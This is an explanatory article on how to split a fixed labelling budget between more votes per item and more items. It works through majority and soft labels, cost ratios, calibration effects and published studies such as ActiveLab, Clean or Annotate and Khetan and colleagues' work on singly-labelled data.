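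*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) addresses the wider choice of whether to collect another vote on a labeled item or a first vote on a new one. Its method gives every item a confidence score and requests the next vote for the item with the lowest score. The score is a weighted average of several estimates of the probability that the item's current label is correct: one from the model, one from each vote received, and one that treats every possible label as equally likely. A new item has no votes, so its score uses only the first and last of these.

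Suppose there are two labels, all weights are equal, a typical rater matches the consensus 80% of the time, and the model gives its preferred label a probability of 70%. A new item scores (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.60. An item with one vote that matches the model's label scores (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67, so the new item goes first because its score is lower. If the vote doesn't match the model's label, the score is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.53, and that item gets a second vote before the new item gets its first.

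Goh and Mueller include the equal chance to lower the scores of items with few votes, so that items with evenly split votes don't take all the new ones. With only two labels this may not be enough, because an item that has split 5–5 scores 0.52 in the same example and goes ahead of all the others. In experiments on images and tables, ActiveLab trained more accurate models with far fewer votes than many popular methods for choosing what to label. However, it depends on a model whose confidence matches its accuracy. An overconfident model would skip the items it gets wrong and then train on the resulting labels, so Goh and Mueller adjust its probabilities to fit the raters' votes and score each item with a copy of the model that wasn't trained on that item.

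### Cancelling votes before they happen

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, instead start with a full schedule of votes and try to cancel the useless ones. A "minority report" is a vote that disagrees with the final majority. Their model uses the image and the worker to predict how likely a planned vote is to be a minority report, and the platform cancels the vote if that likelihood is high.

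They tested this on 196,446 questions about street scenes, such as whether an object is a human being. Ninety-four annotators had given about 1.04 million answers, an average of 5.3 per question. The simulation ran every vote for the first 36 hours, then refitted the model every hour. It cancelled 35% of the votes, saving about 92 hours of work, and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. With daily refitting, it cancelled only about 13% of the votes.

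The result is less surprising than it looks, because only 4.2% of the answers disagreed with the majority, so most of the votes were redundant. The policy also cancelled a vote only if the question already had at least three votes and less than 20% of them were in the minority. With three or four votes, this means the votes had to be unanimous. Most questions had exactly five votes, and once three have agreed, the other two cannot change the majority. At this level of agreement, stopping at three matching votes would cut a five-vote schedule by about 37%, without using a model or changing any labels. Liao and colleagues compared their policy with cancelling votes at random, which is a much weaker baseline than this stopping rule.

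Prediction may still be useful on a platform that has to schedule votes in advance, but it removes more of some workers' votes than others'. At the 35% setting, 9 of 87 workers lost more than half of their later assignments, and 19 lost none. This may only remove careless work when the questions are factual, but when they ask for preferences, cancelling the votes most likely to disagree would make the raters look more united than they are.

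### Letting an AI label first

The company can go further and have an AI model label everything, with people checking only the doubtful cases. Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 pairs, and the company sends the 200 pairs it is least confident about to three raters each. If those 200 include 60 of the 100 mistakes, and the raters' majority is right on 90% of the 200, 20 errors remain among the checked pairs and 40 among the rest. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94% with 600 human votes instead of 3,000.

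If the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the same 200 pairs include only about 20 of the mistakes. The raters leave as many errors as they found, so the company pays for 600 votes without any improvement. A second AI model is a poor check on this, because AI judges make many of the same mistakes. It is safer to have people also label a random sample of the pairs the AI was confident about. A sample of 100 would contain about five errors in the first scenario and about ten in the second. That is enough for a rough warning, but several hundred pairs would distinguish the two scenarios more reliably.

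### Delay and other costs

If the company checks votes before buying more, it has to wait for them. It can shorten the wait by ordering the first δ votes together, and then as many in each round as the leading answer still needs. With a required lead of two and p = 0.8, the average pair takes 1.5 rounds, but about one in 1,000 is still tied after six. The batch isn't finished until the slowest pairs are, so if a round takes a day, a dataset of 1,000 pairs could take a week. Asking two raters, and a third if they differ, never takes more than two rounds and requires no estimate of p, so it is a sensible default for a company that would otherwise buy three votes.

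Early stopping also distorts the vote shares. If each rater has a 0.8 chance of labeling an item correctly, the average correct share under this rule is 0.832, because voting stops when the first two raters agree and a third never gets the chance to disagree. Raters hired for the third vote see only disputed items, so their agreement with others will be low even if they are just as accurate. A company that wants to estimate rater skill or item difficulty should collect a fixed number of votes on a random subset of items.

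The percentage saved shrinks when items are expensive to prepare. At ρ = 0, asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree cuts the cost of an item at p = 0.8 by 23%. At ρ = 10, it cuts the cost from 13 vote-equivalents to 12.32, a saving of about 5% that may not justify a second round.

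## With a fixed budget, when is another vote worth more than another item?

If the company cannot choose how many items to label, its budget determines k. With money for 3,000 votes, it can afford three votes each on 1,000 reported comments, or four each on 750. A fourth vote does not make a plain majority more accurate, so with 750 comments the company should collect up to five votes per comment, stopping at three if they all agree. At p = 0.8, about 360 comments need the extra two votes, for a total of 2,970.

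The company has to choose between more votes per item and more items when it can add items and cares about the labels as a whole, as it does with training data.

### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose the company wants to learn from its comparisons whether shorter answers tend to be better. Say the shorter answer really is better in 60% of pairs, a lead of 10 percentage points over an even split. If each label is right with probability q, whichever answer is better, the share of labels that favor the shorter answer is

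0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.1 × (2q − 1)

Labeling mistakes shrink the lead to 2q − 1 times its true size. This factor is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for coin tosses. At q = 0.7 it is 0.4, so the 10-point lead shows up as a 4-point lead.

The company can detect that lead more easily when it is large relative to chance variation, which is about 50/√n percentage points with n labeled pairs. One vote on each of 3,000 pairs gives a lead of 4.0 points and chance variation of 0.9, a ratio of 4.4. Three votes on each of 1,000 pairs raise q to 0.784 and the lead to 5.7 points, but chance variation rises to 1.6 and the ratio falls to 3.6. The company learns more from the first dataset, even though 30% of its labels are wrong, compared with 22% in the second.

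In general the ratio is proportional to (2q − 1)√n. Its square, n(2q − 1)², is roughly the number of perfect labels that would be equally informative, which comes to 480 for the first plan and 323 for the second. Replacing q with M_k(p), and n with the number of items the budget covers, gives a value for each plan per unit of cost:

value per unit of cost = (2M_k − 1)² / (ρ + k)

Spending is measured in units of the price of one vote. A value of 0.16 means that each unit spent buys as much information as 0.16 of a perfect label.

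### When items are free

At ρ = 0, three votes per item leave the company with a third as many items, so the signal has to grow by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, to make up for the loss. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by (2p − 1)p(1 − p), and the signal rises by twice that amount:

2M_3 − 1 = (2p − 1) × (1 + 2p(1 − p))

Since p(1 − p) is never more than one quarter, the growth factor is at most 1.5, and single labelling is better at every p above one half. At p = 0.7, the factor is 1.42. Dorner and Hardt use this inequality to build intuition for their theorem on comparing classifiers, and they prove the equivalent inequality for every larger odd k. With five votes, for example, the signal grows by a factor of at most 1.875, but it would need to grow by 2.24 to match single labelling.

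They also suggest that asking two raters, and a third only if the first two disagree, could make extra votes more competitive. At p = 0.7, this plan raises the value from 0.108 to 0.133, still below the 0.160 of single labelling. At best, when p is close to one half, it reaches 90% of the value of single labelling.

### When items cost money

Preparation costs change the answer quickly. These are the values at p = 0.7:

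| Cost ratio ρ | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 0.108 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.054 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.033 |

When preparing an item costs as much as one vote, one and three votes per item are almost equally good. When it costs as much as three votes (ρ = 3), five votes per item are best. A budget of 3,000 vote-equivalents then buys 750 items with one vote each or 375 with five, worth about 120 and 170 perfect labels respectively. Any odd number of votes from three to nine comes within 6% of the best value, but a single vote falls 30% short.

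With better raters, the first vote already keeps most of the signal. At p = 0.9 and ρ = 3, single labelling wins again, with a value of 0.160 against 0.149 for three votes and 0.121 for five. In general, three votes beat one when

ρ > (3 − g) / (g − 1), where g = (1 + 2p(1 − p))²

| p | ρ above which three votes beat one | Best k at ρ = 1 | Best k at ρ = 3 | Best k at ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
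| 0.6 | 0.7 | 5 | 13 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If ρ is below about 0.57, single labelling is better for any p and k. Asking for a third vote only when the first two disagree lowers the thresholds in the second column by about half or more, to 0.4 at p = 0.7 and 2.0 at p = 0.9.

### When some items are harder

If items differ in difficulty, the average majority accuracy replaces M_k, provided that difficulty is unrelated to what the company wants to learn. In the earlier batch, raters are always right on half of the pairs and right 60% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 0.8, but three votes raise it only to 0.824, so the signal grows from 0.60 to 0.648, rather than to the 0.792 expected if all pairs were equally difficult. At ρ = 3, three votes are worth 0.070 per unit of cost and one vote is worth 0.090. The equal-difficulty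 formula would have given 0.105 for three votes, leading the company to choose the wrong plan. In this batch, three votes don't beat one until ρ reaches about 11.

The company can allow for this without knowing how difficulty varies across items. When all items are equally hard, two raters disagree at a rate of 2p(1 − p), so three votes multiply the signal by 2 − A, where A is pairwise agreement. When difficulty varies but raters are right at least half the time on every item, 2 − A is an upper limit. At 73% agreement the factor is at most 1.27, so three votes cannot beat one unless ρ is above 2.3.

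That limit may not hold when a batch contains misleading items. In the earlier batch, with an accuracy of 0.75 on 80% of items and zero on the rest, three votes raise the signal from 0.20 to 0.35, a factor of 1.75. That is just enough to beat single labelling even when items are free. But the misleading fifth of the items get wrong labels under either plan, which is a bigger problem than the choice of k.

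### Which costs raise ρ

Most comparisons of chatbot answers have a low cost ratio ρ. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, reports that each human-labelled pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. If the prompt comes from a log and the two answers cost a cent or two to generate, ρ is far below 0.57.

A prompt that takes an expert ten minutes to write costs $10 at $60 an hour, enough to buy at least 14 votes at the prices above. However, a prompt that needs an expert to write it often needs an expert to judge the answers. If judging also takes ten minutes at the same rate, ρ is only 1.

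*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes professional tasks that OpenAI built to test AI models. An expert needs seven hours on average to complete one of these tasks, and each task went through an average of five human reviews. Comparing two pieces of finished work took over an hour, so the seven hours of preparation equal at most seven votes. The ratio of preparation time to voting time, ρ, falls further because each task is used for many comparisons. Seven models were each sampled three times per task, which spreads the seven hours over 21 comparisons, at 20 minutes each. Counted this way, ρ is about 0.3, though 21 comparisons on one task provide less information than 21 comparisons on different tasks.

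Buying existing work is cheaper than commissioning it. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected freelance projects that had cost an average of $633 to produce, and paid freelancers an average of $41 for each existing sample. Only 240 of the 550 projects collected this way are in the final dataset. Rejected items belong in the preparation cost, so each usable project cost more than $90. The evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. At 94% agreement, three votes per item cannot beat one until ρ, the cost of an item relative to a vote, is about 15, unless some projects mislead most evaluators. For three votes to be worthwhile here, each evaluation would therefore have to cost about $6 or less, which is unlikely because the work can involve learning on the job and lengthy analysis of several kinds of file.

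When the items are long runs of multi-step tasks, ρ depends on whether people or AI agents produce them. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), people designed and recorded 850 long computer tasks without AI help, spending about four hours on each. The recordings last 12 minutes on average, so if a rater could judge a run by watching it once, ρ would be about 20, and three votes would be worth buying even at p = 0.9. In *Counsel* (2026), AI agents produced the runs, and each annotator needed 20 to 30 minutes to review one, so every extra rater adds that much time. *Counsel* used three annotators on 15 runs to measure agreement and one annotator on each of the rest, which is roughly the right plan when ρ is low.

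Later votes can also be cheaper than the first. *MAADBench* (2026) estimates that an earlier collection of agent runs cost about $38 per run, with the first annotator taking 35 minutes and four checkers taking 20 minutes each. The first annotator's extra 15 minutes work like a preparation cost, with ρ = 15/20 = 0.75. But if checkers see the first annotator's answer, they may repeat its mistakes, which would make four checks worth less than four independent votes.

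### What the rule leaves out

The value formula includes only errors that average out. If raters favor longer answers regardless of quality, neither more items nor more votes will remove that bias, and a larger dataset will make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Random errors can also be more common on some items than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the chance of a reversed preference depends on the item, partly because longer answers take more effort to judge. Suppose accuracy is 0.9 on short answers and 0.6 on long ones. The signals are then 0.8 and 0.2, so a preference that is equally strong in both groups looks four times weaker among long answers. Adding items doesn't reduce this distortion, but taking the majority of five votes per item lowers the factor from four to 2.7. The formula doesn't account for this benefit.

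The formula also describes how precisely labels measure an average, and a learning algorithm does more than take averages. There is some theory to support extending it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study a version of direct preference optimization that corrects for randomly reversed preferences. They prove that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount on the order of

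1/(1 − 2ε) × √(d/n)

where ε is the share of reversed labels, d is the number of adjustable parameters and n is the number of pairs. Since ε is 1 − q, the first term is 1/(2q − 1), and the guarantee depends on n(2q − 1)², just as the value formula does. With 30% of labels reversed, the same guarantee takes about six times as many pairs as with perfect labels. But this is an upper limit on the shortfall, and the proof assumes a simplified model and one known error rate for all pairs.

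Experiments on reward models don't fit the formula as well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that randomly reversing labels did not affect the models' performance, up to a point. Under the formula, reversing 10% of perfect labels is equivalent to losing 36% of the data. Both can be true if the dataset is already larger than the model needs. In that case, neither more votes nor more items would help much.

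### The formula against trained models

Ipeirotis and colleagues tested this choice directly by giving every item the same number of votes and comparing the resulting models at equal total cost. They simulated votes for the eight datasets from their relabelling experiment, which have 958 to 8,124 examples each and cover tasks such as detecting spam and recognising poisonous mushrooms. In each of 50 runs, they set aside 30% of the examples, with correct labels, as a test set. They used the rest to train a decision tree, a model that sorts items into groups through a series of questions about their features, and then averaged the results across runs.

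The table compares their findings at p = 0.6 with the value formula.

| Cost ratio ρ | Votes per item | Value relative to single labelling | Better trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.54 | Ten votes |
| 3 | 5 | 1.7 | Five votes on seven datasets, tie on one |
| 10 | 12 | 3.2 | Twelve votes |

The formula gives the right plan when items cost money but the wrong one when they are free. By the formula, ten votes per item should have been worth about half as much as single labelling, yet they produced much better trees on the mushroom data. Ipeirotis and colleagues report similar results on the other datasets when votes are this noisy.

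The likely reason is that label errors don't average out in a decision tree. The tree keeps splitting the data into smaller groups, and in a group of five items a few wrong labels can decide the prediction. It also searches many possible splits for the one that best separates the labels, so with 40% of labels wrong it will often find a pattern in the mistakes. Cleaner labels therefore help a tree more than the formula predicts.

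At p = 0.8 the results are closer to the formula. Starting from 50 mushrooms with one vote each, labeling new mushrooms produced better trees than adding votes to the same 50. The repeated votes soon made all 50 labels correct, so further votes were useless, and 50 examples were too few to learn the task well. At p = 0.6, starting from 100 mushrooms, adding votes to the old ones did better. Ipeirotis and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning curve, which shows how a model improves as its dataset grows. New items help more while the curve is steep, and extra votes can become better once it flattens. They also report that at p = 0.8, repeated labeling improved relative to single labeling as ρ rose. This matches the formula, in which five votes overtake one at a ρ of about 2.4.

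The experiment also compared majority labels with soft labels, which keep the split of the votes instead of only the winner. Soft labels trained better trees on all eight datasets at p = 0.6 and ρ = 3, but had no advantage at p = 0.8. The signal calculation gives a reason. An item whose k votes are averaged is worth

(2p − 1)² / ((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/k)

perfect labels. With five votes, this is 0.17 at p = 0.6, against 0.13 for the majority label. At p = 0.8 it is 0.74, against 0.78. When votes are very noisy, the difference between a 3–2 and a 5–0 result is useful evidence about the label. When raters are better, most minority votes are mistakes, and dropping them does no harm.

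*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008), an earlier version of the study, used 12 datasets and found that the average advantage of five votes at p = 0.6 held across cost ratios (ρ) from 1 to 5, not only at 3. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may make correlated errors and that real items differ in difficulty. Their simulated votes had neither problem, so the experiments tested repeated labelling under favorable conditions. An accuracy of 0.6 is low for a task with clear answers, but it is about how often a single rater matched a larger panel's choice between AI responses.

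## Do models learn better from more items or from cleaner labels?

According to the value formula, single labelling is better whenever items are free, yet Ipeirotis and colleagues trained better decision trees on ten very noisy votes per item than on one. Lin and colleagues were the first to study systematically when each approach produces better models. They fixed the total number of votes, treated items as free, and trained models either on single votes or on majorities of three, five or seven. When using majorities, they stopped collecting votes on an item once its majority was certain. They simulated raters who were equally accurate on every item and erred independently.

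Lin and colleagues first tested 12 real datasets with raters who were right 55% of the time. Repeated votes gave the better model on five datasets. They traced the difference between datasets to three factors: how flexible the model is, how accurate the raters are and how many votes the budget covers.

### Flexible models gain more from cleaner labels

Suppose a model is given examples and has to learn that people over 65 count as senior citizens. If it can only choose a single cut-off age, one wrong label at age 30 hardly moves the cut-off, because the correct labels around it outweigh the mistake. More examples help it place the cut-off, since some will fall close to 65. A model that can divide the ages into any number of ranges will instead fit the mistake by creating a separate range around it, which cleaner labels would have prevented.

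Lin and colleagues tried to make this precise with a bound on the model's error. They measured flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of items that a type of model can label in every possible way. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of items needed to guarantee an error below ε is

n ≈ VC dimension / (ε² × (2q − 1)²)

where q is the accuracy of the labels. For a budget of 1,000 votes, they calculated that the best number of votes per item rises with the VC dimension. With raters at 90%, single votes were best for simple models and repeated votes for flexible ones.

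This calculation is weaker evidence than it looks. The main part of the bound depends on n(2q − 1)², as the value formula does, so it favours single votes at any VC dimension. The reversal comes from one of the bound's logarithms, which shrinks as labels get cleaner. With the constants that Lin and colleagues chose, three votes do better than one only where the guaranteed error is about 90% or more, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

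Their simulations are more convincing. They generated two clusters of points, each point with 50 features (measured properties), and used 500 votes at p = 0.75. Logistic regression (which draws one straight boundary between the classes) and support vector machines did best with one vote per item. Decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) and nearest-neighbour models (which copy the labels of the most similar items) did better with repeated votes. Repeated votes also became more useful as the trees grew deeper or as logistic regression received more features.

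The 12 real datasets fit this pattern. Lin and colleagues trained logistic regression on all of them. At p = 0.55, repeated votes beat single votes on all five datasets with 100 or more features and on none of the others. Three of those five had more features than the budget had votes, and the most extreme had 54,877 features and about 2,070 votes. Repeated votes did better at p = 0.75 than at 0.55, but single votes still beat them on some datasets.

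When Lin and colleagues trained decision trees on the same data, collecting repeated votes nearly always worked better than labeling more items, but the trees were less accurate than logistic regression. A developer with noisy labels may therefore gain more from a simpler model than from a second round of votes.

### Moderate raters and small budgets

In the simulations, repeated votes helped decision trees most when raters were moderately accurate. Majorities of five and seven helped most at a rater accuracy of p = 0.65, and majorities of three somewhere between 0.65 and 0.75. At p = 0.55, three votes raise label accuracy only to 0.575, so the tree learns little from 500 votes under either plan. At p = 0.75, three votes cut the share of wrong labels from 25% to about 16%, and with early stopping the 500 votes still cover about 210 items. When raters are nearly perfect, there are few errors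 to correct, so labeling more items works better.

Repeated votes did best when the budget was small, though one might expect them to suit large budgets. Single votes overtook them at a budget of about 4,000 votes for p = 0.55 and about 60,000 for p = 0.75. With very accurate raters, single votes were better at every budget.

In a small dataset, a wrong label may be the only label in its neighbourhood, so the tree will learn it, but in a large dataset correct labels on similar items outnumber it. Adding new items then offsets many of the errors that repeated votes would have removed, and also shows the model new cases. The crossover comes earlier with poor raters because repeating their votes removes few mistakes. The figures of 4,000 and 60,000 apply to one kind of tree on one kind of artificial data, so developers can't use them as thresholds.

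### Judging raters from single votes

Repeated votes also help to identify reliable raters, whereas methods based on agreement fail when each item has only one vote. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, get around this by using the model itself as a second opinion:

1. Train a model on the raw votes.
2. Compare each rater's votes with the model's predictions, and estimate how often the rater gives each label when the model predicts each label.
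3. Use these error rates to calculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Train the model again, with each possible label counting in proportion to its probability.

Suppose there are two labels and the first model is right on 80% of items. A rater who is right 90% of the time agrees with the model on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items, while a rater who clicks at random agrees on 50%. The first estimate of the good rater's accuracy is too low because the model also makes mistakes, but it clearly separates the two raters. In the next round, the random rater's votes count equally for both labels, so the model learns nothing from them. Two rounds were enough in the experiments. The method needs many votes from each rater, and it fails if the model memorises the votes, because it then agrees with every rater.

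Khetan and colleagues also prove a limit on the trained model's error for two equally common labels. If all raters are equally good and the total number of votes is fixed, the limit is proportional to

√k / (1 − 2β)

where β is the average probability that step 3 gives to the wrong label. Single labelling gives the lowest limit when rater accuracy is at least 0.825. At exactly 0.825 the expression comes to 2.37 for one vote and 2.38 for three, so the choice hardly matters there.

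The threshold is probably too strict. For one vote per item, the limit grows as 1/(2p − 1)², while the value formula implies an error that grows only as 1/(2p − 1). The proof requires more than three million votes for a pool of 100 raters. Khetan and colleagues found in their experiments that single votes were best even when rater accuracy was much lower than the threshold.

One experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and 100 simulated raters. About one in five raters was always right and the rest picked categories at random, so only about 28% of votes were correct. On a fixed budget, the new method produced its best model from one vote per photograph. When Khetan and colleagues instead used the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates rater skill from agreement between raters, going from one vote to five improved the model. With a single vote per item, that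 method estimates every rater to be perfect. So repeated votes helped partly by providing information about the raters, which a trained model can supply without extra votes.

On ImageNet, they divided 1.2 million simulated votes in ways ranging from one vote on every image to nine votes on about 133,000 images. One vote per image was again best. They then used real votes from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes in which raters had marked which of 80 kinds of object were present. With a total of 35,000 votes, one vote per photograph beat every plan with two to seven.

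The MS-COCO data also show the limits of weighting. With all nine votes per photograph, models trained on majority labels had an F1 score of 0.433. (F1 combines the share of reported objects that are there with the share of real objects that the model reports.) The new method scored 0.451 and training on the dataset's final labels gave 0.512, so better weighting closed less than a quarter of the gap. This could happen if raters overlook the same small objects, because no weighting can recover an object that nobody marked.

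### The trade-off with real votes

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested the budget question directly by training language models. They had a budget of 12,000 votes, drawn from existing human labels. One plan used single votes on 12,000 items, and the other used the majority of three votes on each of 4,000 items. They also trained on 12,000 items with the datasets' reference labels, which would have required far more than 12,000 votes. The table gives scores averaged over up to three models.

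| Task | 12,000 items, one vote | 4,000 items, three votes | 12,000 items, reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive posts | 81.5 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Textual entailment | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.6 |
| Sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 |
| Answering questions about news | 28.6 | 26.9 | 30.1 |

Single votes gave better results with every model on every task. Cleaning all 12,000 labels would have added between 0.5 and 1.5 points, while moving from 4,000 items with fairly clean labels to 12,000 with reference labels added 1.6 to 3.2 points. On the first two tasks, the lead for single votes was larger than the usual variation between training runs, which was about 0.5 points. The lead was about as large as that variation on sentiment and smaller on question answering, so those two results are meaningful mainly because all eleven comparisons favored single votes.

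Wrong labels hurt the largest of these models, DeBERTa-XLarge, less than the argument about flexibility predicts for a model with 750 million parameters. It had already learned a great deal about language from other text, and probably needed only modest adjustments for each task. A pretrained model can therefore behave more like the single cut-off age than like a decision tree trained from scratch.

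These models and the image models that Khetan and colleagues used are old and small by current standards. A current language model may need so few examples of a task that extra items add little, which would make cleaner labels relatively more valuable. It can also memorise individual mistakes more easily, and the older results don't settle either point.

Chen and colleagues found a slightly better plan than either of the two in the table. They collected single votes on 10,000 items, trained a model, and bought two more votes for each of the 1,000 items whose labels the model found least plausible. On average, this matched or beat single labelling in all four tasks, with gains of 0.1 to 0.7 points. On the sentiment task, about 57% of the chosen items had wrong labels. When they chose the 1,000 items at random instead, a smaller model did worse than with single votes on all four tasks.

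Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues (2023), in *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?*, studied a harder labelling task, in which raters mark where objects are in an image as well as naming them. They used historical documents, on which raters agreed closely, and chest X-rays, on which radiologists often disagreed about abnormalities. They scored models by average precision, which is higher when a model finds more of the marked objects with fewer false alarms.

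| Dataset | Plan | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,922 images, one rater each | 42.7 |
| Documents | About half as many images, two raters each | 41.1 |
| X-rays | 15,000 images, one rater each | 13.4 |
| X-rays | 5,000 images, three raters each | 13.4 |

The extra raters lowered the score by 1.6 points on the documents and made no difference on the X-rays. The choice of raters mattered more. When Tschirschwitz and colleagues left out one group of raters, which had supplied 38% of the document annotations, the score rose to 44.1, compared with 41.9 for a model trained on two annotations of every document.

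### Why repeated votes win only in some experiments

In all of these tests with real votes, single labelling did as well as or better than repeated labelling. Repeated labelling did better only with simulated raters, partly because the simulations assumed that all items were equally hard and that raters made errors independently. Under those assumptions, extra votes corrected more mistakes than they would with real raters.

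Simulation can't be the whole explanation, because Khetan and colleagues also simulated raters for ImageNet and found single votes best. They had 1.2 million votes, while Lin and colleagues used 500 in most of their simulations. Khetan and colleagues also trained neural networks, which tend to learn the general pattern in the labels before they memorise the exceptions. Stopping training before they memorise the exceptions gives these flexible models some protection against wrong labels that a deep decision tree doesn't have.

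The case for repeated votes is strongest when the budget is small, raters are right perhaps 60% to 75% of the time, their errors are independent, and a flexible model is trained from scratch. If any of these conditions is missing and items are cheap, one vote per item is the better first choice.

### Should several votes be merged?

Sometimes a company already has several votes per item, perhaps because it wanted to measure agreement. If three raters chose A, A and B, the company can train on the majority label A, or it can show the model the item three times, twice labeled A and once labeled B. In standard training, the second option has the same effect as a soft label of two thirds A and one third B.

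Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, conclude that separate votes are better when raters are inaccurate or few, and merged labels when raters are accurate or many. Their theory compares two upper limits on error. Keeping the votes separate gives the lower limit if

drop in error rate from merging ≤ (1 − 1/√η) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of items, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and η is the number of independent items that the votes on one item are worth. The idea is sound, since merging removes mistakes but also throws votes away. The formula for η doesn't support the advice, though. It never rises above its minimum of 1 with fewer than 27 votes per item. The right-hand side is then zero, so merging wins whenever it removes any errors at all.

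The experiments give the advice more support. Wei and colleagues added random errors to CIFAR-10 and found that keeping votes separate worked better when noise was high or votes were few, and that merging them worked better otherwise. Separate votes also worked better on two small datasets with six and ten possible labels. On two small datasets with two possible labels, merging usually worked better, perhaps because majority voting removes errors especially well in that case. However, Ipeirotis and colleagues found that soft labels worked better at p = 0.6 on data with two possible labels, so the number of possible labels isn't the only factor.

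With real votes, there is no longer good evidence for keeping votes separate. On photographs with three human votes each, where about 18% of the votes were wrong, separate votes gave 89.8% accuracy and majority labels 89.5%. Chance alone would easily produce such a gap (p = 0.71 in Wei and colleagues' own test), although they present it as a win for separation. On CIFAR-10H, where fewer than one vote in ten was wrong, merged labels were better by about a point, a statistically significant difference.

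### What majority labels do to a model's confidence

Accuracy measures only whether the model's first choice is right. A model's probabilities also matter if a company uses them to decide which comments to send to a moderator, or if it trains another model on a reward model's scores. A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often people give each label.

If 60% of raters would call a comment offensive, a calibrated model should give it a probability of 60%. Majority voting labels 68% of such comments "offensive" with five raters each and 79% with 15, so a model that fits those labels perfectly will predict 68% or 79%. Single votes don't cause this problem, because 60% of them are "offensive" and the model can average over similar comments.

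Majority voting exaggerates small leans among raters. Near an even split, it multiplies them by about 0.8√k, where k is the number of votes per item, so five votes turn a lean of one percentage point into almost two. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) prove a corresponding result for logistic regression in *How many labelers do you have?* They show that, even with unlimited items, training on majority labels inflates the model's scores roughly in proportion to √k, so the model becomes more overconfident as extra votes make the labels more accurate.

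Merging votes also discards information. If the logistic formula correctly describes how raters split on every item, the variance of the estimated boundary between the classes falls as 1/k when the votes stay separate. With majority labels it falls only as 1/√k, because a majority label helps locate the boundary only on items close to it, where the vote could have gone either way, and the share of such items shrinks as 1/√k.

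If the votes are kept separate and the formula is correct, precision depends only on the total number of votes. Three votes on each of 1,000 items are then as good as one vote on each of 3,000, but merging each item's votes makes the first plan worse. This assumes that an item's features fully explain how raters split, so that a new item adds no more information than a second vote on an old one.

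If the formula is wrong, for instance because raters differ in ways it ignores, that equality no longer holds. Part of the error then comes from the mismatch between the formula and the raters, and more votes on the same items don't reduce it. Majority labels still improve as 1/√k. Cheng and colleagues therefore see majority voting as the safer choice for a developer who can't model the raters well.

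They tested these predictions on the Bluebirds images, using 1 to 35 votes per image and counting classification errors against the raters' own votes. Separate votes gave better calibration and fewer errors. But most raters name the wrong species on many of these images, so the result shows that separate votes help a model predict what people will say, not that they help it recognise birds.

### How many votes a soft label needs

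A soft label from three votes is crude, since with two possible labels it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) measured how many votes per item it takes before this stops mattering. Kohli used 3,113 textual entailment items, each with three possible labels and 100 votes, and trained a model on soft labels built from 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 votes per item. Each test was repeated with five versions of the model and five random draws of votes.

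The two main measures were KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human vote shares, and entropy correlation, which measures whether the model is uncertain about the same items that people disagree on. In the table, 0% means the model was trained on majority labels, and 100% means it was trained on soft labels from all 100 votes.

| Votes per item | Gain in matching vote shares | Gain in finding disputed items |
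|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Three votes give most of the benefit on the first measure, because it depends mainly on the share of the most popular label, which a few votes estimate fairly well. To find disputed items, the model also needs to learn how many people chose the less popular labels, and three votes often include none of them. Kohli found a similar difference on conversations rated as safe or unsafe, where three votes gave 90% of the gain on the first measure and 62% on the second.

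Ordinary accuracy was 77.8% with soft labels from 100 votes and 76.9% with majority labels, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer who needs only the most likely label would have seen no measurable benefit from keeping the vote split.

Kohli also compared soft labels with label smoothing, which needs no extra ratings and moves a fixed share of every label to the other options. Smoothing brought the probabilities closer to the vote shares, but it adjusts clear and disputed items by the same amount. The correlation with human disagreement stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 at every strength of smoothing, no better than with majority labels, while soft labels reached 0.64.

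The experiment kept the items fixed, so it can't show whether 20 votes on each of the 2,179 training items are better than one vote on each of 43,580. The models were also small by current standards, and they classified text rather than generating it. Kohli names text-generating models as a next step and expects the exact numbers of votes to vary by task.

### When a split vote is worth keeping

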